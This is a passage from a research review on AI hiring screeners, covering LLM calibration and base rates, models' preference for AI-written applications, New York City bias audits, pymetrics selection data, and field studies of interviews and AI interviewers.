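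Sood also reports a "calibration" result, but a score counts as correct if it falls within a range chosen in advance, such as 8.5 to 10 for a perfect match. The test checks whether the model follows the researcher's scoring rules and doesn't compare scores with interview results.

### How well LLM probabilities match outcomes

None of these experiments groups applicants by their LLM score and compares each group's score with its later results. Research on hiring appears to lack published tests of this kind. One obstacle is access to data. *AutoScreen-FW* notes that its researchers couldn't use employers' evaluations of candidates because these are often confidential.

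The closest substitute is *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used 31 datasets from fields such as finance, medicine and social surveys, each with a known yes-or-no outcome. They turned up to 1,000 records from each dataset into text and asked four models to predict the outcome without any examples. As in resume screening, people with identical records can have different outcomes, so the best possible answer is a probability.

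Ren and colleagues measured expected calibration error. Researchers calculate it by sorting predictions into bands, finding the gap in each band between the average prediction and the share of cases in which the outcome occurred, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each band. The median error across datasets was 24 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 17 for Llama 3.1 8B. In hiring, an error of 24 points could mean that only 46% of the applicants who score 70% are qualified.

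The same models ranked cases moderately well, with median AUCs of 72% and 71%. Often, all of a model's predictions for a dataset were too high, or all were too low. Ren and colleagues conclude that the models could often identify which features mattered but had trouble matching their predictions to how common the outcome was, which is essentially prior mismatch.

A consistent error is easier to fix than a random one, because an employer with some interview results could correct it by shifting all the scores up or down. But the employer would have to compare scores with results again for each use of the tool. For GPT-4o-mini, only 19% of the variation in AUC came from differences between datasets. The rest came from differences between prediction tasks within the same dataset, so a model that is good at predicting who will pass an interview may be poor at predicting who will stay for a year.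 The models' own estimates of how well they would do were a comparatively unreliable guide.

All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may be better calibrated. A more recent paper, *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), still found large errors in models' stated confidence in their answers. Across tasks such as extracting names from text and answering factual questions, average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while the error rate ranged from 3% to 80%. Models were most overconfident on the tasks where they were most often wrong. If the same is true of resume screening, stated confidence would be least reliable for the jobs that are hardest to judge. But the comparison is loose, because a factual question has a correct answer, while a resume leaves uncertainty about the interview.

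### Base rates in the prompt

An LLM screener usually processes one application at a time. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, for example, the prompt contained the posting and a single profile. It did not include the number of vacancies or how many applicants were likely to be suitable, so the model had no direct way to distinguish a pool with a base rate of 50% from one with a base rate of 5%.

Putting the base rate in the prompt can solve this problem only if the model uses it correctly. People often ignore how common an outcome is and rely only on the evidence about the individual case, which psychologists call base-rate neglect.

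Language models can also neglect base rates. According to *CogBias* (2026), a 2024 study by Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found that GPT-4 did so about as often as people do. *CogBias* also cites evidence that both people and language models do better with counts than with percentages. A prompt could therefore say that 50 of 1,000 applicants are qualified, and that the screener passes 40 of those 50 and 190 of the other 950. *BASIL* (2025) reviews an earlier study in which models departed from Bayes' rule more than people did when revising their beliefs, but it also reviews work which found that the probabilities models state in words can be well calibrated.

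Newer models can do the arithmetic, but they may not apply it when it is needed. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) tested eight models on two sets of probability problems. The models answered 96% of standard exercises correctly but only 59% of those designed to have counterintuitive answers. Accuracy fell by more than 20% when the researchers disguised well-known problems, and by up to 34% when the prompt contained a misleading suggestion. A request to rate a resume looks even less like a probability exercise, so a model might fail to use a base rate that it could use correctly in a textbook problem.

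*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) uses a design that could test this in hiring. Researchers described a man and a woman, one a doctor and the other a nurse, and asked a model how likely it was that the man was the doctor. They asked again after adding that one of the two had recently performed surgery. In a separate prompt, they asked how often male and female doctors and nurses perform surgery. Bayes' rule determines what the second answer should be, given the first answer and those rates. An auditor could ask an LLM screener what share of applicants are qualified, how common a credential is among qualified and unqualified applicants, and how likely an applicant with that credential is to be qualified.

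No study seems to have directly tested the effect of giving an LLM screener the true base rate. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) gives some reason for optimism. It asked models to predict how often an AI agent would succeed on a set of cybersecurity tasks, given other agents' success rates on the same tasks. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had calibration errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for simply predicting the other agents' average. The models were therefore doing more than repeating the base rate. But an agent's overall success rate is probably easier to predict than whether one person will pass an interview.

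Until someone runs the test on applicants, it is safer for an employer to correct the scores outside the model, using its own interview results. The employer can then check the correction and apply it the same way to everyone.

### When applicants write with AI

A calibrated score can become miscalibrated if applicants change how they write. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) started with 2,245 resumes that people had written before AI writing tools became widespread. They had several models rewrite each one, then asked the models to compare the versions. The applicant's background stayed the same and only the writer changed, so a preference for one version is a failure of validity.

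The models strongly preferred their own versions of the resumes to the human-written ones. After controlling for quality, Xu and colleagues estimated the bias at 67% to 82% for the major models. They then simulated hiring in 24 occupations and found that applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written resumes. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

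A general preference for AI-written text would produce the same figures, so they don't establish that a model prefers its own writing to that of other models. When Xu and colleagues compared AI-written resumes with each other, DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own to those by Llama 3.3 70B and, less strongly, to those by GPT-4o. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B showed no consistent preference for their own.

A reanalysis of an earlier experiment supports the idea of a shared taste. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, used data in which five models chose between human-written and AI-written descriptions of products, research papers and films. For products, every model chose GPT-4's description over the human one 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges did so only 36% of the time. Models chose their own text just 1.9 percentage points more often than would be expected from how attractive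 the text was to all the models, and this difference could be due to chance. The data would probably have revealed an effect of 3.4 points or more. (Żatuchin is also affiliated with a company, Rankfor.AI.)

Resumes may differ from product descriptions, and newer models may behave differently. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, found evidence of both effects in job applications. They had eleven models write cover letters for 500 candidate-job pairs, then had nine of those models score the letters from 1 to 10. Given only the letter, the scoring models largely agreed on which models wrote best. Letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above average, and those by Llama 3.1 8B, which an applicant can run free on a laptop, scored 0.53 below.

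The differences shrank when the models also saw the applicant's CV, and the largest average advantage fell to 0.12 points. The models' preference for their own letters was then more noticeable, at 0.22 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash but almost nothing for Claude Haiku 4.5. Pagan and colleagues also simulated a contest between 25 strong and 25 weaker candidates for each job. In the worst combination of writing and scoring models, the choice of writing model alone pushed about 1.8 of the 25 strong candidates below weaker ones. They defined "strong" by how closely the CV matched the job description, so the simulation doesn't measure how many applicants lost out who would have done the job well.

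Employers can reduce the models' preference for AI over human writing. Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore who or what had written a resume, and also combined the main model's vote with those of smaller models that were worse at recognizing their own text. These methods reduced the preference by 17% to 63%, so in most cases a substantial bias probably remained.

Suppose 200 applicants score 70 or more and half of them would pass the interview. Then more people start rewriting their resumes with AI, and another 200 applicants reach 70, of whom 40 would pass. The share who would pass falls from 50% to 35%, even though the screener and the applicants' abilities haven't changed. The impact ratio may stay the same if men and women adopt AI at the same rate and benefit equally. If one group adopts it sooner, the ratio will probably change, but an auditor who sees only selection rates can't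 tell whether differences in qualifications or in writing tools caused the change.

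## Published audits and one vendor's records

Published audits and vendors' records cover real applicants, unlike controlled tests, which use applicants whom researchers have invented or altered. But the audits and records that researchers have studied contain little or nothing about how applicants later performed. The audits are also hard to find and often incomplete. The largest set of vendor records, from pymetrics, has no data on later performance either, but it is detailed enough to show how an overall ratio can be acceptable even when the ratios for individual jobs are low.

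### What 116 published audits report

New York City has no public register of bias audits, so Gerchick and colleagues searched the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. Their team of six spent hundreds of hours on the project and found 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024. One report can cover several tools or positions, so they counted each tool and position separately, which gave 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

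In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex. The researchers also treated the comparisons by sex, by race and by both as separate sets of results, and 23% of the sets contained a low ratio. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the rate for white applicants. The others followed no clear pattern.

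Auditors applied the city's formula in different ways. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should be impossible because the formula divides by the highest group's rate. DCI Consulting Group did most of these audits, and its way of combining results sometimes led it to divide by a different group's rate.

Gerchick and colleagues describe no audit that reported accuracy, calibration or applicants' later results, and the fields they list for their dataset don't include such figures. This is indirect evidence, since an auditor could have added a figure that Gerchick and colleagues didn't record. Groves and colleagues (2024) write in *Auditing Work* that some published reports go well beyond the required ratios. But the additions they mention concern how a company manages its algorithms and how ready it is for an audit, so an employer wouldn't learn from them whether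 high scorers did well.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, so the ratios leave them out. In several audits, these applicants far outnumbered the rest.

Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.9. Another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, it passed only 45 of 150 women, and the ratio falls to 0.6. If it passed all 50 instead, 95 of 150 women passed, which is a higher rate than for men.

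Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that gave the number of missing applicants, and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28%. The calculation makes a published ratio of 0.9 less reassuring, though it doesn't show that any particular tool had a hidden disparity.

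BABL AI audited Eightfold's matching model in 2023 and 2024 and reported that it had passed various standards, although demographic data were missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published BABL AI audit that reported a failure.

Missing demographic data would cause similar problems for a test of calibration within groups, but not for a test of overall calibration, which requires only scores and outcomes.

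### Test data, pooled data and cutoffs

Three quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. The researchers couldn't tell which kind the rest used. Some of the test data had little connection with the tool. In one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with Python's random number function, so the scores contained no information about the real tool.

Historical data often came from several employers, and a reader usually couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from HireVue, a vendor of video interviews and assessments, contained many identical numbers. Gerchick and colleagues think these reports probably drew on the same analyses. The city allows employers to pool data, so this may be legal, but an applicant to Pfizer who reads its audit may partly be seeing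 results from an airline and a clothing retailer. In 62% of the audits, the researchers couldn't identify which job the employer used the tool for.

Pooling also makes it hard to use realistic cutoffs, because employers choose different ones for the same tool. Like Filippi and colleagues, Gerchick and colleagues object to using the median instead, and they recommend that auditors measure disparities across the whole range of scores. Some auditors already do more than the minimum. One of Burlington's reports compares the top tier of scorers with everyone else, then the top two tiers with the bottom one, so readers can see whether a disparity appears only at a strict cutoff.

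The law requires a new audit every year, but the researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the successors appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier report, so they would not reflect any later change in an employer's applicants.

### Employers that publish nothing

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 Cornell students check a list of 391 employers in the fall of 2023. The students looked through each employer's website as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes. Eighteen employers had posted an audit report, and 13 had posted the required notice telling applicants about the tool.

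The other 373 employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that their recruiters don't rely on the output enough for the law to apply. Wright and colleagues call this null compliance, meaning that someone who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. One said that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

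Nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports were below 0.8. Much of the difference between this figure and the finding that 53% of audits had at least one low ratio comes from counting ratios rather than audits. A full audit contains 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race and ethnicity, and fourteen for the combinations. If low ratios occurred at random at a rate of 9 in 386, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 38% chance of including at least one.

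Selective publication may also have made the figures look better. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many and perhaps most tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule. Wright and colleagues know of one employer that took down a report containing low ratios before their study began, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

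They can't prove that employers hide bad results, but employers have a clear incentive to do so. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and the employer's own published ratios could help the plaintiff.

### What auditors say about their work

Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other specialists between July and December 2023. Getting data was a recurring difficulty. The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor often holds the records and may not want to share them. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive with the vendor", and others said that nondisclosure agreements blocked access.

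The same auditor said the city gives little guidance on which records to choose and that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Some auditors inferred applicants' race or sex from their names, although the city's rules prohibit this. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women because about half the population is.

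The interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor is. Some advised clients on how to reduce disparities, while others thought giving advice was incompatible with independence. According to the interviews, a few employers had another of their own departments do the audit, which they considered independent enough.

These difficulties arose in audits that required only scores and demographic data. To check accuracy, an auditor would also need interview or job results from the employer, and would have to match each applicant's results to the vendor's score.

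### The Comptroller's review and the city's response

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city enforces Local Law 144. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt, writing for DCI Consulting Group, which conducts such audits, explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how employers posted the results. Neither their article nor DLA Piper's mentions accuracy.

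The department had taken the 32 companies from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, so all of them had published something. To find employers that had published nothing, it relied mainly on complaints. But when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to consult the city's technology office, review audits more carefully and monitor whether employers renew them. Timko and Schmidt report that the department declined to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found, or to set up a process for finding others without waiting for complaints.

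The department may since have become more willing to act. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has led it since early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees. Stronger enforcement could make the published ratios more complete and reliable, but it wouldn't produce evidence about accuracy unless the city also changed what auditors must calculate.

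### One vendor's results, position by position

The pymetrics records don't depend on what employers choose to post. Bommasani and colleagues received individual applicants' scores for 1,746 positions, and the vendor had no right to veto their findings.

The pooled selection rates of 52.5% for Black applicants and 58.3% for white applicants give an acceptable ratio of 0.90, and the vendor's researchers had earlier published similar figures. But the federal guidelines call for assessing adverse impact job by job. Bommasani and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison, with a significance test, for each position with enough data.

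| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected for multiple tests | Share of the group's applications sent to positions in the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

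Some of several hundred tests will look significant by chance. To correct for this, the researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which aims to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5% or less. For Black applicants, that would be at most about four of the 82 flagged positions.

The real number of false alarms could be higher, because Bommasani and colleagues compared each group at a position with whichever group had the highest selection rate there. Choosing the comparison group after seeing the results makes a significant gap more likely. One auditor made the same complaint about the city's formula to Groves and colleagues. But Bommasani and colleagues may also have missed disparities, because about 60% of applicants didn't state their race and many positions had too little data to test.

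### How pooling hides the disparities

Part of the explanation is dilution. The 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, and another 11,513 of these would have passed if the tool had recommended them at the same rate as the most successful group at each position. That is an average gap of 29 percentage points. Averaged over all applications from Black applicants, three quarters of which went to other positions, the same shortfall is 7.5 points.

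Pooling can also mislead when groups apply for different jobs. In this invented example, one position is easy to pass and the other is hard:

| | White applicants passed | Black applicants passed | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier position | 80 of 100 (80%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Harder position | 120 of 300 (40%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 200 of 400 (50%) | 210 of 400 (52.5%) | 1.00 |

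The tool's ratio is below 0.8 for both positions, but Black applicants have the higher pooled rate because most of them applied for the easier position. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

Averaging within an occupation can hide disparities too. For computer and mathematical jobs at pymetrics clients, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the usual threshold, yet 8 of the 48 positions tested showed adverse impact after correction. (This figure appears to be an average of the ratios at individual positions. On the same measure, the ratio for Black applicants across all jobs was 0.84, lower than the 0.90 from the pooled rates.)

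Pooling can still be useful. Bommasani and colleagues could test only 772 of the 1,746 positions for Black applicants, and an auditor who looked only at single positions would have nothing to report about the rest. Publishing both pooled and single-position results would avoid the worst problems of each. But the city's worked example merges all the data, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance doesn't address the difference between the two approaches.

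The disparities appeared even though pymetrics tried to prevent them. An earlier company-funded study of seven pymetrics models found that the company had constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues don't establish why that wasn't enough. One possible reason is that a model can treat groups equally in the sample used to build it but unequally among later applicants.

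### Why a pymetrics score isn't a chance of success

The pymetrics study can't measure calibration because it has no job outcomes, and the tool wasn't an LLM. But the way pymetrics built its models illustrates prior mismatch well.

Each model learned only to distinguish the employer's chosen employees from random players. Some of the employees may have been mediocre, and some of the random players might have been excellent at the job. The models had no examples of people who were hired and then failed, the outcome an employer most wants to predict.

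The score also depends on the mix of examples in the training data. For an ideal model of this kind:

odds of the score = how many times more common the pattern of play is among employees than among random players × (number of employees / number of random players)

An applicant's pattern of play might be three times as common among employees as among random players. If the training data contain equal numbers of employees and random players, the odds are 3 to 1 and the score is 0.75. If they contain nine random players for each employee, the odds are 3 to 9 and the score is 0.25. With the same game results, the applicant passes the 0.5 cutoff in the first case and fails it in the second.

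A developer can compensate for the mix by giving one set of examples more weight, but the employer can't learn from either mix what share of its applicants could do the job. Correcting the scores for the real base rate, as Saerens and colleagues do, would help only if qualified applicants played like the chosen employees and unqualified applicants played like the random profiles.

The average pass rate of 58.2% has the same limitation. It depends on how many applicants scored above 0.5, and the training method doesn't tie that number to the number of vacancies or the share of applicants who would succeed. Suppose 70% of employees and 30% of random players score above 0.5. The tool would recommend 30% of applicants if they played like random players and 70% if they played like employees. A rate of 58.2% could therefore mean only that applicants play more like employees than random players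 do. Those applicants could have the right temperament and still lack the skills for the job.

In one place, Bommasani and colleagues also describe the scores as percentiles. If they are literally percentiles, a score of 0.5 is the median of some reference group, and a pass rate of 58.2% means applicants scored slightly better than that group. On this reading, too, the cutoff is unrelated to the base rate.

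The average position had 2,404 applications, of which the tool recommended about 1,400. If 10% of applicants would pass an interview, precision could be at most 17%, even if the tool recommended everyone who would pass. Employers didn't necessarily interview all 1,400, since some used finer tiers and the researchers don't know how hiring managers used the scores. But an employer that needed a short list would have had to use something other than the 0.5 cutoff.

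Prior mismatch can be especially hard to avoid when employers share a model. In these records, 42 models were used for positions at more than one company. A shared model gave an applicant the same score at each company, even if one company's applicants were much stronger overall. The scores could be calibrated at two companies only if the average scores there differed by as much as the base rates did.

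### Repeated rejections

The same mistake about an applicant can recur across employers. The vendor reused a person's game results for 330 days, so different models judged the same play. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them. Bommasani and colleagues found that, for every number of applications they examined, rejection from every position was more common than it would have been if the decisions were independent. They found no such excess in data from a field experiment that sent applications to 108 large US employers. Those employers presumably screened applicants in different ways.

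They also ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models. Every applicant received a recommendation from at least 52 of them, so by the tool's own standards, nobody was unsuitable for every job. But people don't apply for every job. When the researchers limited the simulation to positions connected to those each person had applied for, an applicant needed about 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

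Some of these repeated rejections may have been correct, since a person can be a poor candidate for several similar jobs. But employers are unlikely to discover the ones that were wrong. An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects might normally interview well elsewhere, which would at least show that someone had made a mistake. The applicant doesn't get that interview when similar models reject them everywhere.

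## Field studies of who is interviewed and at what cost

The pymetrics records end with the tool's recommendation, but a few studies follow applicants further. They show that employers interview many people they don't hire, and that a better screener could considerably reduce that number. No published study seems to have compared interviewers' workloads before and after an employer adopted an LLM screener, so it is unknown how much cost these tools shift, if any.

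### A firm that hired one in ten interviewees

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2020) analyses 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 firm for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Human recruiters read the applications and rejected 95% of them without meeting the applicants. The other applicants had a first interview, and those who did well had several more with prospective colleagues. These interviews took skilled employees away from other work, and about 90% of those interviewed were not hired.

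Some of those interviews were unavoidable. For each opening, the firm received about 200 applications, interviewed about ten people and hired one. Even if all ten had been excellent, the firm would have had to reject nine. But Li and colleagues report that the firm had trouble finding enough qualified people, which suggests that better screening could have helped.

The study estimated what would have happened in 2018 and 2019 if either of two statistical models had chosen the same number of interviewees. One model used the results of earlier interviews to predict each applicant's chance of being hired if interviewed, and selected those with the highest chances. The other added a bonus for applicants whose backgrounds were unusual in the data. If two people had the same predicted chance, it ranked the one with the less certain prediction higher. Interviewing such applicants also provides outcomes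 for kinds of applicants the firm had rarely interviewed.

| Screener | Share of interviewees hired | Interviews per hire | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Women's share of interviewees | Lowest impact ratio by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 10 | 9.4% | 34% | 0.62 |
| Predictive model | 32% | 3.1 | 4.2% | 41% | 0.23 |
| Model with exploration bonus | 27% | 3.7 | 24.3% | 38% | 0.40 |

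The impact ratios are approximate. They are calculated from each group's share of applicants and its share of interviewees, with Black and Hispanic applicants treated as one group. That group has the lowest selection rate in the first two rows, and Asian applicants have the lowest in the third.

All three screeners fail the four-fifths rule. The recruiters have the best ratio but use the most interviews per hire. The firm interviewed 2,275 people during the test period. If the estimated yields held, it could have made the same number of hires with about 710 interviews using the predictive model, or 840 using the model with the exploration bonus.

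The predictive model had an AUC of 64% in the initial data, so it often ranked people wrongly, but the recruiters' preferences had almost no relationship with who was hired.

A calibration test of a tool with an exploration bonus has to use the predicted chance of being hired, not the final score. The bonus is designed to raise the score above that prediction, so the final scores would look miscalibrated even if the predictions were accurate.

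An employer might not be able to use these models as they are, because their inputs include race, ethnicity and sex. Without those inputs, the Black and Hispanic share under the exploring model fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' share, and the estimated hiring yield fell only slightly.

### Estimating results for people who had no interview

The recruiters' 10% was observed, but the models' yields are estimates because many of the people the models selected were never interviewed. Li and colleagues addressed these missing outcomes in several ways.

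One field study began with the applicants who had been interviewed, and compared the predictive model with a model of the recruiters' preferences. Among the applicants on whom the two models disagreed, the firm hired 17–20% of those favored by the predictive model and 5–8% of those favored by the recruiters' model. But this comparison doesn't credit recruiters for any hopeless applicants they rejected before the interviews.

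The yields in the table come from weighting each interviewee according to how many similar applicants the recruiters rejected. Suppose a model selects 100 people with similar backgrounds, of whom recruiters interviewed five and the firm hired one. Each interviewee then represents 20 people, so the estimate is that the firm would have hired 20 of the 100. That estimate would be too high if the recruiters had picked those five for a strength missing from the researchers' data. The recruiters did see a little more than the researchers, such as the name of an applicant's university where the data contained only its rank.

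To check for this problem, Li and colleagues used the firm's random assignment of applicants to recruiters. A recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. If recruiters could spot hidden strengths, applicants who passed a strict recruiter should have done better in interviews than those who passed a lenient one, but they did no better. Among borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they had a lenient recruiter, those with high model scores were more likely to be hired.

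These recruiters also provide rare evidence on how leniency affects the number of interviews per hire. Lenient recruiters sent more applicants to interviews, but their applicants were about as likely to be hired as those chosen by stricter recruiters, so the number of interviews per hire didn't rise. We would expect this if recruiters couldn't tell strong applicants from weak ones. With a more accurate tool, a lenient cutoff would raise the number of interviews per hire, because the additional applicants would be weaker than the rest.

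The main limitation is that the outcome is the firm's own hiring decision, which may be biased. The researchers had performance ratings for only 296 people in the training data, too few to build a model of who does the job well. In this limited data, applicants whom recruiters preferred were, if anything, less likely to get a top rating.

### Whether human reviewers correct the tool

A recruiter who reviews a tool's recommendations could protect interviewers from its mistakes, but only by overruling it in the right cases. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found in *Discretion in Hiring* that managers often overruled a job test in the wrong cases. They studied 15 firms that introduced the test for low-skilled service workers at different times in different locations. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimated that testing increased the time new hires stayed in the job by about 15%. Among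 managers with similar applicants, those who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with worse hires.

This doesn't mean that managers should always defer to a score. The test in these firms evidently contained useful information, but overruling a badly calibrated tool might improve hiring. Length of employment is also only one outcome measure, though an important one in jobs with high turnover.

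People can also follow bad advice. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues gave 528 online participants four minutes to choose three of five candidates for an interview. Two white candidates and two candidates of another race were about equally qualified, and the fifth was unqualified. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations to control their bias.

For high-status jobs, participants without AI advice chose a white majority about 49% of the time. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the AI's bias was moderate, at a level based on tests of real language models, participants favored white candidates about as often as the AI did. Even participants who considered the recommendations poor were influenced by some of them.

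Professional recruiters might be more careful, especially with more time. The four main candidates were about equally good, so participants could follow the advice without choosing weaker ones. The researchers also discarded every trial in which someone chose the unqualified candidate, about 15% of the total. The experiment is strong evidence that biased advice can bias human decisions, but it can't show whether reviewers would stop a tool from passing too many unqualified people.

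The result also raises a problem for Local Law 144, which doesn't cover a tool whose score is one of several equally important factors. An employer could honestly describe its process that way while its recruiters followed the score most of the time.

### When AI conducts the interview

Employers can reduce interviewers' workload by having AI conduct some interviews. In the largest experiment, reported in *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service workers in the Philippines for large US and European firms. The company rejected few applicants before the interview, so the interview was its main screening stage.

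Between March and June 2025, the company randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between them. The human and AI interviewers followed the same guide. Applicants then took a test of language and analytical skills, and a human recruiter decided whether to make an offer.

| | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applications assigned | 13,557 | 40,103 |
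| Share receiving an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Applications per offer | 11.5 | 10.3 |
| Median time from interview to offer, among remote applicants who started the job | 2.58 days | 6.69 days |

AI interviews also increased the share of applicants who started work by 18%, and the share who stayed at least a month by 17%. Among people who accepted offers, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to start the job and 6% more likely to be there a month later. This suggests that the additional offers didn't come from recruiters becoming more lenient, since the people who accepted would then have been expected to do worse. Jabarian and Henkel report in a 2026 version that the hired workers were no less productive, although *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, notes that the productivity records don't cover every hire.

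The experiment didn't measure the hours that recruiters worked, so it isn't clear how much of their time the company saved. They no longer had to conduct the interviews, but they still had to review recordings and transcripts. Applicants also waited longer for a decision, and the whole process took a median of 22 days with AI and 19 with a human interviewer.

Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs about $2.48 in a low-wage country, compared with $1.30 to $3.03 for an AI interview, excluding a one-time setup cost. At these prices, an employer can afford to interview many people who are unlikely to get the job. The result may not apply to interviews conducted by several highly paid specialists. Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory position at PSG after the study, though the company had no role in the analysis.

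The AI interview didn't necessarily take applicants more time, because it replaced a human interview of similar length. When offered a choice, 78% of applicants chose the AI, perhaps partly because they could schedule it sooner. But 5% of applicants interviewed by AI ended the conversation because they didn't want to talk to a machine, and another 7% of the interviews had technical problems.

Adding an AI interview for people who would previously have had none takes more of applicants' time. *Better Together* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers advertised four jobs and invited all 4,323 applicants to an AI interview lasting 30 to 40 minutes. Only 1,108 completed it, and together they spent roughly 550 to 740 hours in interviews with no human interviewer present. Seeing the AI's reports led recruiters to select candidates with weaker resume scores but stronger skills, as assessed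 by the AI.

An audit that uses scoring rates would leave out the 3,215 people who didn't complete the interview, because they have no interview score. If women were more likely than men to drop out because of the AI, for example, the impact ratio could remain at 1 while the employer lost many female applicants.

Surveys suggest that some applicants dislike AI interviews enough to withdraw. About 63% of US applicants have had one, according to Axios (2026), and 38% say they have withdrawn from a hiring process because it included one. That 38% isn't directly comparable to the 5% who refused in the Philippines, because the survey counted people who said they had ever withdrawn, while the experiment counted refusals during a single application.

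### Three reasons why interviewers' workloads change

Interviewers may meet more people because a screener has become more lenient, or because more people have applied. AI interviews can reduce their workload while increasing the total time that applicants spend in interviews. In this invented example, each employer makes one hire, a human interview takes an hour and an AI interview takes half an hour:

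| | Applications | Share given a human interview | Interviewers' hours | Applicants' hours in interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| More lenient screener | 100 | 15% | 15 | 15 |
| More applications | 150 | 10% | 15 | 15 |
| 40 AI interviews, then 5 human ones | 100 | 5% | 5 | 25 |

Interviews per hire rise by half in both the second and third rows, so telling them apart requires the share of applicants who get an interview. In the last row, applicants spend two and a half times as long in interviews as before, but the change looks like a large improvement if the employer counts only its own staff's time.

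### What recent recruiting data show

Most of the recent figures on interviews come from companies that sell recruiting software. These companies benefit if employers feel overwhelmed by applications, and their customers may differ from other employers.

Axios reports that Ashby, one of these vendors, counted about 291 applications per hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021. The data cover more than 100 million applications for 200,000 jobs, according to HR Dive. Ashby's *Recruiter Productivity* (2026) reports that hiring teams interview 52% more applicants than in 2021 and hold more interviews per hire.

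*The 2026 recruiting benchmarks report is almost here*, from another vendor, Gem, also shows an increase, with interviews per hire up 33%. Technical jobs now require 35 to 36 interviews and 26 hours of interviewers' time per hire. One candidate may have several interviews, so fewer than 35 people may be interviewed for each hire. The 26 hours, more than three working days, gives some idea of how much time interviewers can lose when a screener passes the wrong people.

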